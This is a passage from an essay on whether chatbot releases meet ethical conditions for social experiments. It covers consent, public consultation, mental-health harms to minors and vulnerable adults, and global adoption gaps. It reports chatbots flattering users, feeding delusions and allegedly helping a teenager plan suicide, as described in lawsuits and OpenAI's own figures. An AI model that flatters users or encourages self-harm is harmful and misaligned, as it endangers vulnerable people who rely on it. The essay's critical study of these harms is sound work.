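Some people choose to use ChatGPT, some use it because an employer or a school has adopted it, and others never use it but are still affected by it. Van de Poel wants all of them to know about the experiment (condition 10), have a say in it (12) and be able to withdraw (13), and he wants democratically legitimate bodies to approve it (11).

### What users agree to

When ChatGPT's first users opened it in late 2022, they saw a fairly honest notice. It described the chatbot as a free research preview and explained that OpenAI wanted outside feedback to improve its systems and make them safer. It also warned that answers could be wrong and that OpenAI's trainers might read users' conversations. This notice comes close to satisfying condition 10. OpenAI later dropped the "research preview" label, and the line under the chat box eventually said only that ChatGPT can make mistakes.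 The company still explains on its safety page that it learns about risks from real use, but few people read that page before using the chatbot.

Users may also not know when the experiment changes. In April 2025, OpenAI "quietly pushed" the flattering GPT-4o update (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*), so a very large number of people used a model with a new personality without being told.

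The terms and settings that users do see mostly cover whether the company may train future models on their conversations. By late 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all trained on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opted out. Anthropic had previously not trained on ordinary consumer chats by default. In August 2025 it asked users to decide by early October, with the switch already set to "on". If they left it on, the company could keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Google told users of its Gemini chatbot that human reviewers read some conversations, and it kept those for up to three years even if users deleted their own copies.

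Clicking "accept" is weak evidence that people understood what they agreed to. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child. Nearly all of them missed the clause, and most skipped the privacy policy.

Even a user who reads everything gains control only over her data. If she switches off training, she is still exposed to the model, and the company still finds out from people like her whether it flatters or misleads. She can stop using the product, which satisfies much of condition 13 for adults who came to it freely, though minors are a harder case. But withdrawing doesn't undo past use of her data. Anthropic, for instance, told users that switching off training later would not remove their chats from models it had already trained.

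### Employers and schools

When managers accept the terms of an AI system their firm is adopting, employees bear the consequences. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to this situation because people at work also learn a technology's effects only gradually after its introduction.

Employees' data is often better protected than private users', since OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' conversations by default. But employees have less choice about whether to use the system. An employee who refuses may damage her career, and a student who refuses may fall behind classmates who use it. Neither can withdraw in the sense of condition 13 unless the employer or school offers another way to do the work.

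An employer can more easily give people a say. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that uses AI software to write notes during medical appointments. Clinicians report the software's mistakes in their own words, and the hospital can use patterns in these reports to press the developer for changes or to warn its staff. The clinicians did not choose the product, but they have some influence, as condition 12 requires. Patients depend on the clinician to notice if the software records their medication wrongly.

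### People with no account to close

A pensioner who has never opened a chatbot can lose her savings to a fraudster who uses one, and a translator can lose clients to chatbots. If a model could cause a catastrophe, it would also endanger people who had never heard of its developer. The 2026 breaches showed on a small scale that even an unreleased model can harm outsiders.

These non-users have no settings to change. They may know that AI exists, but the pensioner probably can't tell that a model wrote the message that deceived her, let alone which model. She also can't opt out of other people's use of AI.

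Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, traces the lack of checks partly to the software industry's habit of "continual beta", in which companies release unfinished products and observe people using them (*AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, Issues in Science and Technology). People often don't know they are subjects in large experiments of this kind. Developers are also building generative AI into the software underneath other applications, so people would find it hard to avoid even if they tried. Taylor objects that regulation often makes individuals responsible for their own safety even though they are the experiment's subjects.

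Her claim that generative AI has "no formal mechanism for considering potential harms" is too strong today, because some laws now require audits and risk reports. But those laws mostly regulate what the developer does, and don't give the people exposed a role like that of a research subject. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company that tests certain high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them must generally get informed consent from its test subjects, who can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. That rule no longer applies once the system is on the market, although far more people are then exposed.

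### Why nobody can ask everyone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that in medicine one patient can overrule many physicians. That patient's refusal doesn't prevent the next patient from having the drug. But if the consent rule for test subjects were extended to everyone, any one person could veto the whole release, which is one of van de Poel's objections to individual consent.

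In practice almost nothing would get through. Suppose 99.9 percent of people would agree to a release, and each decides independently. In a town of 10,000, the chance that nobody objects is

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045$$

or about one in 22,000. For a product with more than a billion users, the chance is zero for all practical purposes.

A veto protects the person who objects, but it also withholds the product from people who wanted it and never agreed to go without it. Some of them may need it badly, for instance because they can't afford a tutor or a lawyer.

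Collective approval therefore has to take objectors seriously without giving each of them a veto. The body that decides must answer to the people exposed and know roughly what the developer knows about the risks. It must decide before the release and be free to refuse, rather than only comment afterwards. Its approval must also expire, because accepting a chatbot in 2023 does not mean accepting an agent that works unattended in 2026. A national legislature could meet these requirements for its own citizens, but not for people in other countries.

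### Asking a thousand people

Developers have tried to consult the public. In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic decisions about how AI should behave. Nearly a thousand teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not be binding, at least for now. The ten teams built ways of collecting opinions and turning them into rules for a model, and in January 2024 OpenAI announced a new team to continue the work.

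One of OpenAI's sample questions for the grants was when, if ever, an AI assistant should offer emotional support. Two years later, after the GPT-4o update, the company admitted that it had not prioritized this kind of use in its safety work.

Anthropic's exercise had a more concrete result. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to let about 1,000 Americans help write a "constitution", the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's list and another on its own. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, but the first showed less bias in all nine social categories tested.

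Anthropic did not adopt the public's list of principles for its products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI ran a similar consultation in 2025, when it surveyed more than 1,000 people in different countries about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they disagreed.

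The main weakness here is how little the participants could decide, not how few of them there were. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate public opinion to within about three percentage points, however large the population. But the participants could influence only how a model answers, not whether, when, or to whom the company releases it, and the company chose which of their suggestions to accept. This gave them some influence over how the experiment runs, but condition 12 also covers how it starts and ends.

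The consultations also measured what people wanted at one moment, mostly before they could know how a model would turn out. A participant who approved a principle in 2023 could not later withdraw her approval.

### Consent that people can take back

Dai and colleagues tried to solve this problem in a proposal first published in 2025. They point out that in democratic theory the consent of the governed is a continuing process. Citizens choose a government, but they must also be able to object to what it does and eventually revoke their consent. Research on "democratic AI" has concentrated on the initial choice and neglected people's ability to object.

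In their remedy, aggregated individual reporting, people report specific bad experiences with an AI system. An administrator, which could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body, combines the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns lead to action. In their hypothetical version for ChatGPT, many reports of dangerous flattery would lead OpenAI to restore the previous model and investigate why its tests had missed the problem.

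The model for this is the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. A single case of heart inflammation after a Covid vaccination proves little, because people also get it for other reasons. An unusually large number of cases is a reason to investigate, and later analysis of the reports showed that the problem was concentrated in younger men. The American database of complaints about banks, by contrast, focuses on settling individual complaints. It forwards each one to the bank, which has to respond, but a customer whose complaint is settled may never learn that thousands of others had the same one.

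Dai and colleagues think ChatGPT's users got a rough version of this in April 2025. People posted absurd examples of flattery on Twitter, others shared them, and OpenAI could see that the complaint was widespread. Reports of people whose long conversations had fed delusions appeared on Reddit at about the same time, but as separate personal stories, and they led to no comparable response from OpenAI. The researchers admit that delusions are also harder to fix. Even so, a safety system shouldn't depend on whether people find a failure funny enough to share.

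Non-users could also file reports. A man could report that a chatbot had been telling his partner for two weeks that she was a "chosen one", which a thumbs-down button would never pick up. This would be an improvement for people close to a user. It would help the defrauded pensioner less, because a report has to concern a particular system and she doesn't know which one the fraudster used. It would not help with a catastrophe, because the first report would come too late.

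The word "revoke" also overstates what the mechanism can do by itself. OpenAI could ignore the results if it ran the mechanism, and a nonprofit running it would have to rely on the press or the courts because nobody would have to obey it. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, collected volunteers' reports of bad YouTube recommendations in 2020 and 2021. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. For people to withdraw consent by complaining, somebody would need the power to make the developer act once the reports reached an agreed level. As far as Dai and colleagues know, no public mechanism of this kind is in mainstream use for AI, even without that power.

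### "Some bad things"

In making OpenAI's argument about adaptation, Sam Altman has been unusually open about the harms of release. In an interview for the first edition of Politico's newsletter *Decoded*, published on 4 October 2026, he said the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" and for people "having the agency". He added that some bad things would happen "as society figures out the resilience", according to Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026).

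Altman was willing to accept some hacks, misuse and scams, but not "the really catastrophic risks", including "a serious loss of control to AI", as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI CEO Says AI’s Benefits Are Worth ‘Bad Things Happening’* (2026).

Some of Altman's critics overlooked this exception. According to Common Dreams' *'Global Financial Crisis? Mass Extinction?'*, Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether the "bad things" meant losing tens of millions of jobs, mass surveillance, a mental health crisis among children, a global financial crisis or mass extinction, and called for an immediate pause. Altman had already excluded the last of these, but his remarks leave the others somewhere between ordinary scams and a loss of control. The exception is also hard to apply. No developer can reduce the risk of losing control of a frontier model to zero, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

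Illinois governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, objected that Altman shouldn't decide for humanity which bad things it has to accept, according to a paraphrase in Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians*. Florida governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, agreed. "I didn't think he got elected to make that decision for us", he said, according to IBTimes Australia's *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI*. Both governors were in effect asking for condition 11.

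Altman also appealed to autonomy, the principle behind all four conditions. He rejected the idea that a single laboratory should keep a dangerous technology and hand out the benefits, calling it "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that Anthropic, the rival Altman was contrasting himself with, replied that the rules it proposes apply only to frontier models.

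Altman has a point about concentrated power, and adults shouldn't need a company's permission to use a helpful tool. But the agency he wants to protect is the user's, and a scammer's access to a better model gives no agency to the person being defrauded. Elected bodies could also set the terms of release, which is a third option besides releasing the technology widely and keeping it in one laboratory.

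### Does inaction count as approval?

Developers have a good answer to much of the objection about consent. More than a billion people use OpenAI's products each week, and most of them chose to do so themselves. Elected governments could have restricted these products at any time since 2022 and have mostly chosen not to. Most new consumer goods go on sale without a parliamentary vote, and few people call that undemocratic.

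People can use a product and still wish it didn't exist, so free use is weaker evidence of consent than it looks. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues showed this for social media in 2023. On average, American students in their experiments wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while their classmates kept it, but would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up. Nobody has shown that the same is true of AI, and a chatbot is useful even if nobody else has one. But a student who uses ChatGPT because her classmates do is in a similar position, so her subscription doesn't show that she approves of its release.

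The argument from government inaction depends on why governments didn't act. President Trump has opposed new restrictions and said existing law enforcement is enough, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says AI Benefits Warrant Accepting Some Risks*. He won an election, so this is a decision by somebody with democratic legitimacy, whether or not it is a good one.

Other politicians have left the decision to someone else. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules than the people developing AI, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed*. Congressman Ted Lieu replied that by that reasoning Congress could never oversee medicine or aircraft. In Florida, leaders of the state House let DeSantis's proposed AI "bill of rights" fail because they thought the matter belonged to the federal government,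 but if Congress in turn defers to the industry, neither the state nor Congress has approved anything.

Companies have also influenced what legislators do. Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker who championed an AI safety bill, lost his congressional primary in 2026 after AI companies spent millions against him, according to Boston 25 News' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*. He may have lost for other reasons, but other lawmakers will have noticed the spending. An industry that campaigns against a legislator for regulating it can't treat a lack of regulation as the public's free approval.

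Opinion surveys give a more direct view of what the public wants. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. About six in ten wanted more control over AI's role in their lives. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if this slowed AI development, and 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules.

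Answering a survey takes little effort, and people who ask for rules may dislike the ones they get. Respondents also weren't asked whether OpenAI should have released ChatGPT, and many who want rules would surely have said yes. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public has accepted release on the developers' terms. They also predate the incidents of summer 2026, after which Bores said the issue's importance to voters had "climbed dramatically".

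Some elected bodies have acted. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, who signed the state's AI law, writes in The Contrarian's *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm* that its main duties require companies to publicly explain their systems' risks, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and undergo yearly independent audits. The duty to explain risks directly addresses condition 10, for non-users as well as users. After the November 2026 elections, Pritzker asked the incoming Democratic Congress for federal rules on AI safety and privacy, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* (2026). Illinois has come closer to condition 11 than Washington because its legislature has set terms for developers, but none of the duties Pritzker lists would let the state refuse a release.

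## What happened to minors and vulnerable users?

Consent protects people least when they are too young or too ill to weigh a risk. Van de Poel's condition 14 therefore requires experimenters to exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection or ensure that they particularly benefit. Chatbot developers at first barred younger children but hardly enforced the rule.

### Age limits without age checks

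By March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and told users under 18 to get a parent's permission, but OpenAI checked neither. At the end of that month, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because it had no age check. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks, then restored it after adding a step that asked users to confirm their own age, which a child could pass by lying. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, also accepted American users from the age of 13.

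Age labels were still in dispute three years later. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight American states sued OpenAI that October over safety claims they called unfounded, including the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app.

In a Pew Research Center survey in autumn 2025, 64 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used chatbots, and about three in ten said they did so every day. In spring 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, found that 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, a chatbot for personal conversation. About half of teenagers used one at least a few times a month.

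Adults also turn to general chatbots for company. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Younger adults did so more often. This use was mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, so rules that cover only companion apps would miss most of it.

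### Distress in the chats

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of its weekly users showed signs of serious distress. The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people assume 800 million weekly users. *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (Zeff, 2025) reported a slightly higher total at the time.

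| Sign in a week's conversations | Share of users | Out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding up the rows would count them twice. OpenAI gave no separate figures for minors.

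These numbers measure distress that people showed in their chats, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Any service this large has many suicidal users. In a 2023 US government survey, about 5 percent of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Someone may tell ChatGPT about a plan because the chatbot encouraged it, or because they were already desperate and nobody else was awake. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

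The estimates are also rough, because rare signs are hard to count. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others would produce about 1,000 false positives, more than the 700 real cases. It would also miss people who hide their distress.

OpenAI tested its models on difficult conversations and reported how often their responses met its guidelines. In conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, responses from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 met them 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for an updated version. The rate rose from 77 to 91 percent for self-harm and suicide, and from 50 to 97 percent for emotional reliance.

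OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so ChatGPT fails far less often in ordinary use than in these tests. But if it gave a bad answer to even 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, that would be 12,000 people.

The improvement is probably real, because outside clinicians also preferred the new model. They found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from it than from GPT-4o. But when two clinicians rated the same answer, they agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI trained the model on its own guidelines and then graded it against them, so the automated scores are less convincing than the clinicians' ratings.

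### Four weeks with a chatbot

OpenAI also helped run a randomised trial of ChatGPT running on GPT-4o, though only after the model had been on the market for months. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), seven researchers from MIT and four from OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

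The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three kinds of chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. Participants talked about whatever they liked, an assigned personal topic or an assigned impersonal one. The researchers then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which means excessive or compulsive use that causes harm.

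Across all groups, people ended the month very slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. For the same amount of use, people with a voice chatbot were a little less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed, but this advantage faded with heavier use. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot.

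The most worrying result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for where they started on these measures. But the researchers did not assign how much time each person spent, so some people may have talked to ChatGPT more because their month was going badly.

The trial also reveals little about the people condition 14 is meant to protect. The average participant was 40 and used the chatbot for about five minutes a day. At OpenAI's estimated weekly rates, a random group of this size would include one or two people with signs of suicidal planning, and probably at most one with signs of psychosis or mania:

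$$981 \times 0.0015 \approx 1.5 \qquad 981 \times 0.0007 \approx 0.7$$

Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial, in which 2,028 participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers changed the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to vary in even steps how relationship-seeking its replies were.

In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was four points, because people tired of the warmer versions and grew to like the colder ones. The warmer versions also made people about six points sadder when conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. This may help explain why some users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

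About 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern, an increase of about four percentage points. For people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate is one more in every 11. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect, and they estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that level.

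After a month, the warm versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional health or social lives. They lifted people's mood during conversations, but this effect faded. People who talked about emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health at the end than those who talked about politics.

### The lawsuits

Trials like these are far too small to detect suicides. The most serious claims about chatbots come from bereaved families, and courts have hardly begun to test them.

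In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that one of the company's chatbots had drawn him into an abusive relationship. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech.

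In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders, settled Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). As a result, no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

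Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork. In their complaint, summarised in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), his parents allege that ChatGPT made him dependent on it, discouraged him from telling his family about his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that ChatGPT's memory recorded his age. If this is true, OpenAI's monitoring detected the risk but the company did not act on it.

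OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's suicide. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company blames Raine's "misuse" of the chatbot and points out that its terms forbid users to seek advice about suicide. It also says that the complaint quotes his chats selectively, that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly sought help from people around him.

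Whatever its legal merits, the argument about terms is a poor one for safety, because a clause is unlikely to protect a suicidal 16-year-old who has probably never read it. The argument about earlier suicidal thoughts is more serious, since a court would have to work out what ChatGPT added to existing dangers. But under condition 14, a history of suicidal thoughts is a reason to protect a user better.

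A California court grouped 12 cases against OpenAI in February 2026, including the Raines', according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by 1 December. The two sides were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would spare the company the stricter liability for defective products.

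Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His case is especially relevant to whether OpenAI's safeguards work because he died more than six months after the company's crisis update. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that ChatGPT had information that he was 15 and that he asked it about ending his life 23 days before he died, but that nobody alerted them.

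Mathias's family said he had started using ChatGPT in 2023, when he was 12 or 13. His father told reporters that the family had thought he was "totally safe". Parental controls do little for a child in this position, because parents have to know of a danger before they set up the controls.

Age rules don't protect vulnerable adults. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that Adams, who took no part in the conversations, was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit proceed alongside hers, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was procedural and did not address whether the allegations are true.

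### Years from warning to safeguard

Developers have added many protections since 2022. The table pairs each of the main ones with an early public warning of the same problem. Earlier warnings may exist, so the delays between warning and protection are minimums.

| Problem | Early public warning | Safeguard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors on ChatGPT | March 2023: Italy's data protection authority objects to the lack of age checks | September 2025: parental controls | 30 months |
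| | | January 2026: software that predicts whether a user is under 18 | 34 months |
| Minors on companion apps | February 2023: the same authority acts against the companion app Replika | November 2025: Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | 33 months |
| Suicide after long conversations | March 2023: Belgian press reports a man's death | October 2025: OpenAI's update on crisis responses | 31 months |
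| Delusions | August 2023: psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raises the danger in a medical journal | October 2025: the same update | 26 months |
| Emotional dependence | August 2024: OpenAI's own system card for GPT-4o | October 2025: OpenAI adds it to its standard tests | 14 months |

The table slightly understates what the companies did, because they already had weaker protections before these dates. OpenAI had long tested its models' answers about suicide and trained them to recommend helplines. Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024. Predicting age also reduces privacy, since the software has to study how people use their accounts, so a cautious company might reasonably take time over it.

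It is hard to believe that parental controls needed 30 months of engineering. OpenAI announced them a week after the Raines sued and introduced them about a month later. It also announced that ChatGPT would no longer discuss suicide with users under 18. The lawsuit and its publicity probably sped up these changes more than anything OpenAI had learned from its own monitoring.

Since January 2026, a California law has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The companies must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

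### Could developers have tested for this?

The general danger was well known, though nobody could have predicted which teenager would come to harm. In 1976, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that even brief contact with ELIZA, a simple program he had built in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist, could produce delusional thinking in normal people. OpenAI had written its own tests for self-harm content by 2022. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, it reported that some testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model and called for further study of emotional reliance.

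Yet OpenAI launched GPT-5 a year later without good tests for much of this. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress at launch. The 27 percent score comes from tests OpenAI reported two months later. Those tests required difficult conversations, clear guidelines and advice from clinicians, all of which OpenAI could have obtained before launch. Condition 1 requires developers to use such safer ways of learning first.

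OpenAI could have learned what to test from adult users, without including 13-year-olds in the first years of the experiment. It may have needed some real use, since a tester who has never seen someone talk to a chatbot for hours every day may not think of simulating it. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in very long conversations, and it later based new tests on real-world scenarios.

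A company could also run a small trial before each major release. Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent, monitored their participants throughout, and found growing attachment within four weeks. A trial of that size would miss rare disasters, but it could show that a new model makes people more dependent than the last one did.

### People who find help

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can give people a supportive place to work through their feelings and guide them to friends, family or professionals. Many people can't afford a therapist, and a chatbot is available at two in the morning. If developers had kept every vulnerable person out, some would have lost help they valued. This is an argument that the experiment meets condition 14 in the last way, because vulnerable people gain particularly from it.

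Many users say chatbots have helped them. Ryan McBain and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 13 percent of the 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 they surveyed had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93 percent of those found it at least somewhat helpful. In an earlier survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said without prompting that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These reports deserve to be taken seriously, but people tend to rate flattery highly, and a survey of current users leaves out those who quit or died.

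In experiments, Julian De Freitas and colleagues also found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. They measured this mostly right after a conversation and over one week, so the result is compatible with the four-week British trial, in which the effects faded.

The best evidence of benefit comes from a 2025 trial by Dartmouth College researchers of Therabot, a chatbot they developed for therapy. The 210 participants were adults who had depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen by 51 percent on average among those with depression who used Therabot, a clearly better result than in the group without it. But the researchers watched the conversations and could step in when someone was in danger. The trial is therefore good evidence that a supervised, specialised chatbot can help ill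 adults, but much weaker evidence about teenagers who talk to a general chatbot without supervision.

Refusing to discuss suicide with teenagers may not be safe either, because a teenager who has told nobody else may give up when the chatbot ends the conversation. Thubron notes that OpenAI relaxed some restrictions on mental health topics a month after imposing them.

Therabot's researchers dealt with this problem by having people ready to help, which would be expensive at ChatGPT's size. Spending ten minutes a week on each of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 trained full-time staff. That is a large workforce, but a possible one for a product with 800 million users. The staff would also have to read some very private conversations.

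## How unevenly are risks and benefits spread across the world?

Even if a developer protected every child and every suicidal user, its experiment would be unfair if one part of the world got most of the benefits and another bore most of the risks. Van de Poel's condition 15 requires dangers and benefits to be distributed fairly across groups. Countries differ in their access to the models, in how well the safeguards work for their people, in their share of the gains and in their voice in decisions. These differences don't always go together. A woman in Haiti who has never used a chatbot misses the benefits of using one and avoids its flattery, but a fraudster abroad can still use one against her.

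Developers have a serious argument that releasing models widely and cheaply is the fairest available way to distribute them. New medicines and machines have often taken decades to reach poor countries, but within months of ChatGPT's launch, anyone in much of the world with a phone and an internet connection could use it for free. If a company offered its models only to customers it trusted, it would probably choose rich ones.

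### Is the gap closing?

OpenAI has some evidence for this argument. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia and in countries with low human development. The company attributes part of this growth to its free plan and its cheap Go plan. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English.

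In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) went further and announced that the adoption gap was closing. Its map, however, shows only how countries moved in a ranking of messages per person, and a country can rise in that ranking while falling further behind the leader. This would happen if monthly messages per person rose from 10 to 15 in one country, from 12 to 14 in its neighbours and from 100 to 160 in the leading country. OpenAI does report that use grew faster in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania than elsewhere, but the map in its *Signals individual data* (2026) also gives only ranks.

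Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product from anonymous device data, adjusted for internet access and market share. The figures for 2025 come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), those for early 2026 from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), and the latest from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

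| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between rich and poorer countries has clearly widened in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed. Relative to where they started, poorer countries are adopting AI about as fast as rich ones. Microsoft has an interest in these figures because it sells AI and owns a large stake in OpenAI, though it has little reason to advertise a widening gap. The measure also leaves out some newer services. According to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, Microsoft plans to include more of them in its next report and expects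 China's figure in particular to rise.

Anthropic's data on its own product show a much steeper divide. The company divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means that use per working-age person matches the world average. In the June 2026 data, Australia scored 6.40, Brazil 0.96, Honduras 0.26 and Haiti 0.14, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*. Use per working-age person was about 46 times as high in Australia as in Haiti. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the 20 leading countries accounted for 48 percent of use after adjusting for population, up from 45 percent in the previous report.

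GDP per capita explains this uneven adoption well, according to Anthropic researchers cited in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. But income doesn't explain all of it. Uruguay scored nearly twice as high as Brazil, and Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) ranked the United States, where most frontier models come from, only 21st in the world, with 31.3 percent of working-age people using AI.

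### What a cheap plan can do

India is the best test of cheap access to AI. OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Go plan there in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, and in November it began offering Indians a free year. Google offered 18 free months of its paid Gemini plan to many customers of the mobile network Jio.

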